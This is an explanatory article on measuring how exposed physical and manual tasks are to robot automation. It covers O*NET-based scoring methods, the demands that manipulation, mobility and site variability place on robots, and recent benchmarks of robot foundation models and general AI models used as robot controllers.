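# Measuring how exposed physical tasks are to automation by robots

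## Tasks, occupations and what an exposure score measures

In labour economics, exposure measures how far a technology could do, or speed up, the work that makes up a job. A high score does not mean that the job will disappear. Researchers usually give each occupation a number so they can compare electricians with accountants or add up the exposed work in a whole economy. The best-known scores concern software, especially large language models, the AI behind chatbots. Two scores for robots appeared in autumn 2026, in *How exposed is work to robotics?* by Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), three economists at MIT and New York University, and *What work can robots do?* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Scores for software and scores for robots rank jobs in quite different orders, but both treat a job as a bundle of separate activities, only some of which a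 machine may be good at.

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave this task approach its modern form in a 2003 paper on how computers had changed the demand for skills. They sorted tasks into routine or non-routine, and cognitive or manual. A task is routine if a programmer could write down all the rules for doing it. Bookkeeping is routine and cognitive, repetitive assembly is routine and manual, and legal writing is non-routine and cognitive. They classed cleaning buildings and driving trucks as non-routine manual work. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, make people more productive in non-routine cognitive tasks, and have little effect on non-routine manual tasks.

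That last expectation has held for some jobs but not others. A machine that learns from examples does not need a programmer to write out the rules. Anthropic now ranks driving among the jobs most exposed to existing robots, while nursing and general repair remain among the least exposed. Researchers still label tasks routine or non-routine, but a non-routine task may now be one that a machine can do.

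### What O*NET records

Most exposure research draws on O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements, each a sentence describing one thing that workers in a particular occupation do. Electricians, for example, connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers and other components. A sentence like that gives the action and the object, but it usually leaves out how high the ceiling is, how old the wiring is and who else is working in the room.

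O*NET also rates 52 abilities for each occupation. Abilities are lasting traits of a person that affect performance, such as finger dexterity, control precision or written comprehension. Each ability has an importance rating from 1 to 5 and a level rating from 0 to 7. Speaking clearly may be as important to a receptionist as to a trial lawyer, but the lawyer needs a higher level of the ability. Some exposure scores, including that of Sartor and colleagues, use these abilities instead of the task statements.

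Another set of ratings, called work context, covers conditions such as heights, bad weather and cramped spaces. These ratings describe whole occupations, so a researcher can learn from them that electricians often work in cramped spaces, but not which of their tasks take place there.

Occupational analysts first filled the database, and surveys of workers and occupation experts have updated it since, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, a guide for users of Oregon's labour-market statistics. Release 31.0 included new task ratings for 205 of roughly 900 occupations, so the ratings for most jobs date from earlier releases.

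### From task scores to an occupation score

To score an occupation by its tasks, a researcher needs a score for each task and the share of working time that each task takes. Task scores usually run from 0, where the technology is no help, to 1, where it can do the task. The shares add up to 1. The researcher multiplies each task's score by its share and adds the results:

occupation score = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

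Here a is a task's score, s is its share of working time and n is the number of tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) set out the method in this form in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*. They note that the shares add up to all of the working time, so if every task scores either 0 or 1, an occupation score of 0.3 means that exposed tasks fill 30% of the working week.

In a made-up example, an electrician has four tasks. Robots score 1 for drilling anchor holes in ceilings, 0.5 for mounting conduit (the tubing that protects cables) and pulling cable through it, and 0 for both connecting wires and tracing faults. The table shows the result for three ways of dividing the electrician's week among these tasks.

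| Task | Robot score | Mixed work | New office tower | Repair calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill anchor holes in ceilings | 1 | 15% | 40% | 5% |
| Mount conduit and pull cable | 0.5 | 35% | 40% | 10% |
| Connect wires at panels and sockets | 0 | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Trace and repair faults | 0 | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| **Occupation score** | | **0.325** | **0.60** | **0.10** |

For the electrician with mixed work, the score is 1 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.325. The score for the office tower is six times the score for repair calls, even though the robots are identical in all three columns. A researcher without data on time who weighted every task equally would get 0.375, which matches none of the three scores. O*NET has a single entry for electricians, so a score built on it averages tower work and repair calls together.

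The 0.5 for conduit is also ambiguous. It could mean that a robot can do half of all conduit runs, that it halves the time a person needs, or that it can do the whole task but only in a building laid out for it. The formula gives the same total in each case, but the consequences for an electrician would be very different. Measuring how often the machine succeeds is one way to make the score more definite. In its reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic has weighted the tasks in each job by the model's success rate and by their importance to the job. A comparable success rate for robots would require many recorded attempts at each physical task, in places like those where people do it.

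A more basic objection to adding up tasks is that the task list may leave out part of the job. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's impact on work and argued that a narrow focus on tasks may overstate the effect on whole occupations. Research on job performance also covers what people contribute around their listed tasks, including how they adapt when circumstances change. On a building site, an electrician might notice that a plumber's pipe now occupies the planned cable route and agree on another one. If no task statement describes this work, the sum omits it and gives the exposed tasks too large a share.

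### Where the time shares come from

O*NET has no data on how long tasks take. Workers surveyed for it report whether a task is part of their job and, if it is, how often they do it, on a seven-step scale that ends at "hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi turn these answers into yearly counts. A daily task counts as 260 occurrences a year, and an hourly one as 2,080, the number of hours in a full-time working year. They average the counts across workers, with a zero for anyone who never does the task, then divide each task's average by the total for the occupation. The result is the task's share of occurrences, which equals its share of time only if every task takes equally long.

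For manual trades, the assumption that a task's frequency reflects the time it takes can be badly wrong. Suppose an electrician spends four hours a day fitting out a distribution board and, once an hour over an eight-hour day, takes five minutes to check that a circuit is dead. Over 260 working days, fitting out the board accounts for 260 of the 2,340 task occurrences, or 11%, but about 86% of the time spent on the two tasks.

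Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much the assumption matters by supposing that non-routine tasks last longer than routine ones. When non-routine tasks took twice as long, the original shares still accounted for 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. When they took five times as long, the figure was 56%. This is reassuring for the economy as a whole, but much less so for the building trades, because the test lengthens every non-routine task by the same factor. In an occupation where nearly all the tasks are non-routine, the factor cancels out and the shares hardly change, however much the real durations differ.

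Other researchers use cruder weights. Some weight all tasks in an occupation equally, and others count the tasks that O*NET labels as core twice as heavily as the supplemental ones. Frequency data at least reflect how concentrated work is. The median occupation in Bouquet and Sheffi's data has 19 tasks, and on average the three largest make up about 31% of the work. An error in scoring one of those three affects the occupation's score more than an error in scoring a task that workers do twice a year.

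The choice of weights also matters when researchers combine scores across occupations. Using a single set of task scores for language models, Bouquet and Sheffi found that tasks exposed through software built on such models made up 42% of US labour but about 52% of the wage bill, because workers who do those tasks earn more than average.

### Five separate claims

Public discussion of automation often conflates five claims about a task such as drilling anchor holes in ceilings: that the task is exposed, that a robot can do it, that a robot can do it at a competitive cost, that firms have adopted the robot, and that workers have lost their jobs as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence.

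Drilling is exposed if the capabilities of robots are relevant to it, now or in principle. Sartor and colleagues measure exposure in this sense and describe their scores as an upper bound, because the scores do not account for present hardware, cost, safety rules or firms' willingness to buy. The scores also do not distinguish a robot that replaces the worker from one that helps.

Saying that a robot can drill the holes means that an existing machine has drilled them to an acceptable standard, under conditions that the speaker should state. Anthropic also uses the word "exposure" but bases its index on this stronger claim, so the two robot scores measure different things. Its researchers find that robots today can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in the US economy, which amounts to 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings.

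Cost is a separate matter. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive, meaning able to produce the same output for no more than a worker costs, in only 0.3% of job tasks.

Adoption can lag behind capability even when the technology is cheap. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic found that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, while observed use of Claude covered 33%. Robots face further delays because someone has to buy, deliver, install and maintain them. But companies may also adopt robots before the robots are cheaper than workers. A contractor, for example, might pay more for a drilling robot because overhead drilling injures shoulders or because no worker is available.

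Displacement is the hardest of the five to establish. If a robot drills all the holes, the contractor may employ fewer electricians, or keep the same number and finish sooner. Jobs also change in content. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an economic model of the effects of AI, treats a job as a bundle in which some tasks stay the same, some become easier for the worker, some pass to the machine and some are new. Anthropic reports that over the past 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment than other jobs. Many of the same jobs also declined when factories moved abroad, so this correlation across occupations does not establish how much of the decline robots caused.

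### Kinds of robot and grades of evidence

Whether a robot "can do" a task also depends on who is controlling it. A scripted robot repeats programmed movements, such as welding the same seam on every car body in a factory. It works as long as each part arrives in the expected position. A remotely operated robot follows a person's control. This can keep the operator out of danger or save them a journey to the site, but the work still takes their time. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and adjusts its movements to carry out a task a person has set.

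Anthropic restricts its index to autonomous physical machines that sense and act. This includes automated car washes and warehouse arms but excludes surgical systems that a doctor controls throughout, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. The definition admits some simple machines, since a car wash needs very little sensing. Many robots on working sites are only partly autonomous. For example, a machine may steer itself along a corridor but hand over to a remote operator when it meets a stack of plasterboard. A video of such a machine does not show how much of the work people did.

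The result of a robot demonstration depends as much on the conditions, which the demonstrators choose, as on the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that the model Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, completed a set of tasks with a four-legged robot about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had. The teams were Anthropic employees without robotics expertise, and they competed in a warehouse. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can quickly learn to operate an unfamiliar robot, but it was not meant to show how the robot would cope on a muddy site. The researchers also wrote that language models were far from having solved robotics.

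A field trial tests a robot on a working site, where it must deal with dust, other trades and a schedule. Trials are much better evidence of what a robot can do in ordinary conditions, provided that the people running them report failures and the hours staff spent standing by. The manufacturer's engineers often attend, and a customer who bought the robot would have to pay for their help or do without it.

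Deployment, meaning regular paid use, is direct evidence of adoption, and if customers keep paying over several years it is also some evidence about cost. A review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, found that the tasks in commercial deployment were relatively simple ones that purpose-built systems already did well, such as warehouse picking, delivery and underwater navigation. Robots could not yet do the harder tasks in the review reliably enough for widespread commercial use, whichever method developers had used to train them. The review predates the latest models.

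## Manipulation, mobility and site variability

Robots already do delivery and warehouse picking commercially, and each task is easier in a different respect. A delivery robot has to cross part of a town, but it never handles anything delicate. A picking arm grips thousands of different products, but its base stays put in a warehouse that the operator has arranged around it. Electricians and plumbers rarely have either advantage. Their work requires manipulation, mobility and an ability to cope with varied sites, and a robot can be good at one of these and useless at the others.

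### Defining the demands

Manipulation means grasping, moving, joining or shaping objects, by hand or with tools. Its difficulty depends partly on how much force a task needs and how finely the worker must control it. For example, an electrician has to tighten a terminal screw enough to avoid a hot spot without stripping the thread. Difficulty also depends on tolerance, the error in position that the task allows. A cable on a tray can sit a centimetre out of place, while a wire has to enter a terminal a few millimetres wide. Soft materials such as cable, insulation and sealant change shape in the hand, so a robot may not be able to locate the end of a wire from the position of its fingers. Tools make manipulation harder because they move the point of contact away from the hand. A person can feel through a screwdriver whether its tip has seated in the screw, but a robot needs some other way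 to detect this.

Mobility means getting the worker or machine, with its load, to the work and holding position there. It depends on the terrain, any ladders or scaffolding on the route, reach, and payload, which is the weight the worker or machine must carry. Improving one of these often worsens another. A longer arm reaches a higher ceiling but bends more and needs a heavier base to stop it tipping, and that base may not fit in the lift. Holding position matters because tools push back. A person on a ladder braces against the force of a hammer drill almost without thinking, while a drone can easily reach the same ceiling but has nothing to brace against.

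Site variability is how much workplaces differ from one another and change from day to day. Houses differ in layout, materials and age. A corridor that was clear on Monday may have a pallet of tiles in it on Tuesday. Other crews walk through the work area, leave things in it and sometimes alter other people's finished work. Some conditions, such as an unrecorded pipe behind the plaster, stay hidden until the work begins. A good map of the building can show the layout and, if someone updates it daily, objects such as the pallet, but not conditions that nobody knew about.

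Manipulation and mobility are things a worker does, while variability is a property of the site. A robot copes with variability if it can still grasp and move when conditions change. Roboticists call this ability "transfer", meaning that the robot can do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining.

### The same panel in three places

Wiring an electrical panel, the cabinet where a building's circuits meet, requires very different abilities in different places. In a factory, a worker wires panels at a bench, with the cabinet at a comfortable height. Every panel of a given model has its terminals in the same positions, and a machine has already cut and labelled the wires, so the job requires little beyond dexterity.

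When an electrician wires a panel, the finger work of stripping a wire, pushing it into a terminal and tightening the screw hardly differs from place to place, but much of the rest varies with the site. In a new office building, the electrician first has to get the cabinet up to a plant room and fix it to the wall. The drawings usually show correctly where the cables come in, but a cable may be too short because someone has rerouted a duct, and painters may be using the room. In an old house, the panel may be in a cupboard under the stairs, where the electrician has to kneel to work. Old insulation may crumble at a touch, and previous owners may have added circuits without labelling them, so the electrician has to find out what each wire feeds before connecting anything.

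Some jobs require mobility but little else. For example, a technician may climb a fixed ladder inside a wind turbine to photograph a row of bolts near the top. Taking the photograph requires little dexterity, and the site varies little because towers of the same model are alike inside and no other crew is working there.

| Job | Manipulation | Mobility | Site variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire a panel at a factory bench | High | Low | Low |
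| Wire a panel in a new building | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rewire a panel in an old house | High | Medium | High |
| Climb a turbine tower to photograph bolts | Low | High | Low |

### Why an average misleads

Scoring the demands in this table from 0 to 1 and averaging them would give the factory bench and the turbine tower the same score, even though a fixed arm that wires panels perfectly could not climb the ladder.

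An average score is especially misleading for a task that requires a robot to handle manipulation, mobility and site variability all at once, because failing at any of them means failing the task. If a robot meets each demand on 90% of attempts and the failures are independent, its average is 90% but it completes the task on only 73% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The gap grows when the robot has one serious weakness. At 90% for manipulation, 90% for mobility and 20% for variability, the average is 67% but the success rate is only 16%. Perfecting manipulation would raise the success rate to 18%, while raising the variability score to 90% would bring it to 73%.

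The 73% figure assumes that the three kinds of failure are independent, but dust on a camera lens could spoil both the steering and the grip. If the failures always happened together, the robot would succeed 90% of the time. If they never did, it would succeed 70% of the time, so 73% is close to the worst case when each rate is 90%. Second attempts raise the success rate more than overlapping failures do. A robot that notices each failure and gets one more try, with the same chance of success, meets each demand 99% of the time and completes 97% of the tasks. A second try is possible when a wire slips out of its terminal, but not when the robot drills through a hidden water pipe.

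Firms can also have a person meet the demand that the machine cannot. *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's review of robots (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes a machine called Stretch that unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person can. An employee first has to bring the machine to the right place. Assessing the demands separately shows which part of the work such a machine would leave to people.

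Multiplying scores makes sense only when they are success rates. Many exposure scores measure something vaguer, such as a technology's relevance, and for those a researcher can treat the hardest demand as the limit on the whole task. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a working paper from George Washington University, apply this weak-link reasoning to AI in general. They rate each task separately for cognitive complexity, physical difficulty of deployment, and legal or professional restrictions, and take the highest barrier as the limit.

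### What O*NET records and omits

O*NET covers manipulation better than the other demands. Of its 52 abilities, 21 are cognitive, 10 concern the control of movement, 9 are physical and 12 are sensory. The movement abilities include manual dexterity, which is skill in moving the hands and arms quickly to grasp or assemble objects, and finger dexterity, which is precise finger movement with very small objects. For mobility, O*NET has ratings of stamina, balance and strength. Its work-context questions cover how often people work outdoors, at heights or in cramped positions, and how much of their time they spend on ladders, scaffolds or poles. In their 2013 study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne used the two dexterity ratings and the one for cramped spaces to measure physical bottlenecks to computerisation.

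All of these ratings describe what a job requires of people and omit much of what makes it hard for a machine. The 12 sensory abilities cover sight, hearing and speech, but not touch. No rating measures how precisely parts must fit or distinguishes stiff materials from floppy ones. One question is about the importance of being exact, but an accountant may give the same answer as a machinist.

O*NET has almost no information on site variability. It has no question about how much workplaces differ from one another or change from day to day. A roofer on an estate of identical new houses and a roofer who repairs old churches could give the same answers about heights and weather. Factory panel wirers have their own entry, but a single entry covers both electricians who work in new office buildings and those who work in old houses.

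Averages hide variation within an occupation too. If half of the workers are outdoors every day and the other half never are, the mean answer on the five-point scale is the midpoint, which means working outdoors about once a month. O*NET also publishes the spread of answers to each question, but not individual workers' answers, so researchers cannot tell whether the people who work in cramped spaces also work at heights. This matters because a robot's success rate depends on how often such demands coincide.

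### Two other ways to classify physical work

*A comprehensive European database of tasks indices for socio-economic research* (Bisello, Fana and colleagues, 2021) presents a database that separates the content of work, which may be physical, intellectual or social, from the methods and tools people use. It is a joint report by the European Commission and Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. The database divides physical content into strength, dexterity and navigation, which means moving through irregular or changing spaces. The methods include how repetitive and standardised the work is. Some of the data come from an Italian survey modelled on O*NET.

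The database lists each job separately by industry, so an electrician in construction has a different entry from an electrician in manufacturing. This improves the measurement of site variability, although it does not separate work in new buildings from work in old houses. The navigation category combines moving around with coping with change, and a warehouse robot may move around well but cope badly with change.

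Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga designed their scale of deployment difficulty with machines in mind. For each task, they consider what it would take for AI to halve the time a worker spends on it, and grade the physical difficulty from D0 to D4. Purely digital work is D0. Work that requires sensing or moving through a place, without touching particular objects, is D1. Handling objects is D2 if someone could engineer the whole workspace around the task, and D3 if the setting is partly unpredictable. At D4, a worker must see, move and handle things at the same time, and a five-second pause would cause failure.

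On this scale, the factory bench would rate D2, and the new building and the old house would both rate D3. Climbing the turbine tower would rate D1, the same as walking through a hotel lobby, because the technician only looks at the bolts. The scale therefore distinguishes orderly from unpredictable settings only for work that involves handling, and it does not rate tasks as more difficult because of ladders, rough ground or heavy loads.

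Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's score handles compound task statements better than most. O*NET's "diagnose and repair heating systems", for example, combines reasoning with work by hand, and a single rating has to average them. They split such statements using O*NET's list of detailed work activities, turning 18,796 tasks into 23,850 pairs of a task and an activity. Three language models rated each pair and reconsidered their disagreements after reading one another's reasoning. When the researchers repeated the process on 420 tasks, any two runs agreed on the physical grade 88.6% of the time. The models rated each task from O*NET's text and the occupation's overall working conditions, so the ratings contain no more information than O*NET about differences between sites.

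In March 2026, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimated that D2 tasks were 3 to 5 years from automation and D3 tasks 7 to 15 years. They gave no date for D4. They also noted that AI can change who does a physical task even when it does none of the physical work. One of them repaired household plumbing without a plumber, using photographs and Claude.

### Fourteen tasks in early 2026

Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks in their February 2026 review, using the best robot of any shape for each task. They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots now in use.

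| Grade | What robots had done | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assemble flat-pack furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a computer; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sort parcels on a conveyor; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
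| Pilot deployment | Real work in limited areas or roles | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work to the standards of the field | Pick and place varied items; manoeuvre underwater |

Three of the four tasks in the top two grades consist mainly of moving from one place to another. Small errors matter less in navigation than in manipulation. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but it cannot pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much. These tasks cover only the easier part of mobility, and none requires a robot to carry a load up a ladder and then hold a tool steady at the top. Endurance is another limit, since the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge.

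Cable work shows how much the setting matters for manipulation. The battery maker CATL has humanoid robots plugging connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and reports 99% reliability at human speed. Another robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. But no robot had attempted to wire a whole desktop computer, where space is tight, the view is poor and the cables have to follow narrow routes. An electrician working in a cupboard under the stairs faces similar difficulties and also has to deal with unlabelled circuits.

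Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Long hours make up for some of this. A robot that is three times slower but works 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work, while one that is ten times slower does two. On a building site, this helps only if the robot can work after the other trades have left for the day.

None of the 14 tasks in the review involves construction. Rivière and Denain write that construction sites are much harder for robots than warehouses because they are unstructured and always changing, and that construction robots mostly handle single steps such as bricklaying or surveying.

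### Robot foundation models and transfer

Most of the manipulation results in the review came from robot foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The Toyota Research Institute compared one pretrained model with single-task models in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs. The pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

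These models have also weakened the assumption that robots need force sensing for tasks such as turning a key. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, had robots turn keys in locks and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. The designer of the challenge told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had expected both tasks to need force sensing. The robots could not do the tasks dependably with vision alone, however. Across all the tasks in the challenge, they succeeded about 52% of the time, according to Rivière and Denain.

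Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck between demonstrations and useful work, and they found good evidence of transfer for only two household tasks. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar bedrooms nearly as well as one trained in them, though it often failed on the first try. Robots that could turn a key had not been shown to open a different lock.

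Robots may also find a new location easier to handle than a familiar object in an unfamiliar state. Nobody had tested the kitchen robots on a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food, and the equivalents in the building trades are seized valves and crumbling insulation. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) attributes the weakness to training data, because specialised action models remain tied to the robots and situations in their recorded examples.

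### General AI models as robot controllers

Researchers have also connected robots to general AI models, which developers train mainly on text, images and code. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job into small steps and other software turned each step into movements. Models still did badly in mid-2026 when they controlled a robot's movements themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports that several models directly controlling a simulated robot arm completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None got a humanoid robot up from the floor. The models did far better when they supervised a separate network already trained to control the robot, but none could steer a real four-legged robot once around an office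 corridor. They missed turnings or continued as if they had turned when they had not.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and within weeks it briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. According to Williams, it could specify exact gripper positions as well as give high-level instructions. The robotics company Galbot then tested it on separate kinds of physical demand in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra reached 92% success at following spoken-style route instructions and 82% at searching for objects. Working with a trained robot policy, it reached 48% on a set of gripper tasks and 38.7% on tasks that combined moving around with handling objects. The combined tasks had the lowest success rate of the four, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the figures do not test the multiplication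 rule.

Speed remains a serious obstacle to using such a model directly. In one of the Galbot Team's simulations, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The researchers paused the simulated physics during the calls. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, Williams notes, so a robot that relied on it would need a smaller model for when the connection fails, as it might in a basement.

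One way to avoid the delay is to have the AI model write the robot's program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on a test in which a two-armed robot ran such programs on eight tasks, without using the model during the trials. Each task ran 30 times on the same platform. The 92% success rate is strong evidence that robots can do bench work like the factory panel, but weak evidence that they can work in the cupboard under the stairs.

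In other tests, the remaining weakness was physical execution. In *VICTR* (2026), Astra planned capably when controlling a real two-armed robot, but robot-specific policies carried out the movements better. The RoboColiseum benchmark produced similar results in October, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report. Four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated policy at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to hold the handles. Image noise and a partly blocked lens lowered all four models' scores, which matters for sites full of plaster dust.

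Progress since then has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tracks five benchmarks and counts the tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. The share of such tasks rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply after stalling for a year. Robots were still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

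Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested general models on a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times and then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation scene, despite the unfamiliar rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes overall and fitted a part onto a moving cart every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The scenes had no other workers and nothing hidden behind a wall.

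Working near people is also hard because a robot that misunderstands its surroundings can endanger them. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always responded safely to the written descriptions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

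## What the established exposure scores say about manual work

Most of the well-known exposure scores date from before general AI models could control robots, and many deliberately exclude robots. Construction and repair jobs rank near the bottom, but whether this means automation will spare them depends on how each score treats tasks that need hands.

Research on exposure has concentrated on software. Of the 19 studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used O*NET data. Fifteen defined AI by its capabilities, and the other four by how people use services such as Claude and Copilot. In the reviewers' summaries of these definitions, robotics appears by name only once, as one of the nine areas in which the OECD tracks AI's abilities. As far as the reviewers knew, nobody had yet linked those areas to occupations on a large scale.

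### Halving the time with a language model

Many later scores borrow from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Raters judged whether access to a language model could at least halve the time an average worker needs for a task, with no loss of quality. In the paper's main measure, a task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, usually with core tasks counting double.

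The researchers told the raters to imagine a worker with a laptop, the language model and any software or computer hardware that the task mentions, but no other physical tools. One of their worked examples was about inspectors who adjust, clean or repair products to correct defects. They explained that the right label was 0 because the model has no body and more than half of the task requires hands. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and left the others to annotators who knew OpenAI's models well but came from a narrow range of occupations.

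Physical tasks score 0 because of how the researchers defined the technology. Under the same instructions, connecting a wire to a circuit breaker would still score 0 for a much better model, even one that could steer a robot arm to do the job perfectly.

The human raters and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately, and neither found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations. These include pile-driver operators, stonemasons, cement masons, power-line installers and tapers, who seal the joints between sheets of plasterboard. The human raters' scores averaged 0.04 for occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, which have about 3.1 million workers, and 0.42 for those that require no on-the-job training. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that manual work was not exposed to language models "for the time being".

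A few manual jobs have high exposure scores, for reasons that have little to do with the manual work. The researchers were surprised to find barbers fairly exposed, and they attributed this to not weighting tasks by their importance to the job. A barber's task list includes haircuts but also clerical work, which a language model can help with.

### Matching abilities to AI applications

The economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans did not rate tasks at all. For their 2021 index, they chose ten AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and speech recognition, and asked online survey respondents whether each one was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. None of the ten involved moving anything in the physical world. An ability's relatedness, r, is its total across the applications, and an occupation's score is a weighted average:

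occupation score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₅₂r₅₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

The weight w combines how important the ability is to the occupation with the level the occupation requires.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reading has a relatedness of 8 and manual dexterity a relatedness of 1. A clerk's job gives reading a weight of 3 and dexterity a weight of 1, so the clerk scores (24 + 1) ÷ 4, or 6.25. An electrician's job gives reading the same weight but dexterity a weight of 5, so the electrician scores (24 + 5) ÷ 8, or about 3.6. Both jobs require the same reading ability, and AI could help equally with it. The electrician scores lower only because the greater weight on dexterity pulls down the average.

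This method puts the building trades even further from office work than the example does. In a later version of the index that covers only language modelling, construction and extraction jobs have the lowest average of the 22 job families, 1.33 standard deviations below the mean occupation, and computer and mathematical jobs have the highest, 1.45 above it. When Sartor, Seamans and colleagues replaced the AI applications with robot capabilities, the order of the families almost reversed.

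### What people use Claude for

In March 2026, Anthropic published observed exposure, a measure that adds evidence of actual use. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it above 0 and it appears often enough in people's work with Claude. Tasks that Claude performs automatically get full weight, and tasks that a person does with Claude get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

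Under this method, a physical task such as unblocking a drain will rarely appear in the data, because a chatbot can't do it. If it did appear, its earlier rating of 0 would rule it out. Tasks rated 0 made up 3% of observed use. About 30% of US workers have an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers. Anthropic gave pruning trees and operating farm machinery as examples of work that AI still couldn't do.

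The measure is a reasonable guide to where Claude is already changing work, but for manual jobs it adds almost nothing to the 2023 ratings, because the researchers used those ratings to decide which tasks could count.

### Workers' ratings of AI output

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested what models could do instead of estimating it, to learn whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks or steadily across many. They first had GPT-4 screen 18,786 O*NET tasks for those on which a text-only model could save more than 10% of a worker's time. It kept 11,768, or 63%. The instructions placed tasks with significant physical manipulation, such as hands-on equipment repair, below the threshold.

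GPT-5 then wrote short work scenarios for the remaining tasks, and a further check removed any scenarios that a model could not complete in text. For each scenario, people with experience in the occupation rated answers from five of 41 models, without knowing that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 or more out of 9 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,800 ratings, and 60% of the answers met that standard.

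Language models did well on building-trade tasks in this test. Workers accepted 68.4% of the answers in construction and extraction and 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, the highest rate of any job family. In computer and mathematical jobs they accepted 55.6%. The screen had already removed the purely physical tasks, and the scenarios cover only what someone can write down, so these figures don't show that language models are better at building than at programming. If a task consisted of planning a conduit run and installing it, a model could pass by writing a good plan.

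Sartor and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the acceptance rate by the share of each family's tasks that passed the screen. The product is an estimate of the share of all tasks that language models complete without human edits.

| Job family | Tasks passing the screen | Answers accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | about 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
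| Computer and mathematical | about 94% | 55.6% | 52% |

The 18% and 94% come from dividing the last column by the one before it. Construction has a higher acceptance rate than computing, so the gap between them comes entirely from the screen. Even if workers accepted every answer, construction's figure in the last column could not rise above about 18%. Mertens and colleagues project that the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue. If that held in construction, models would complete at most about 17% of all its tasks.

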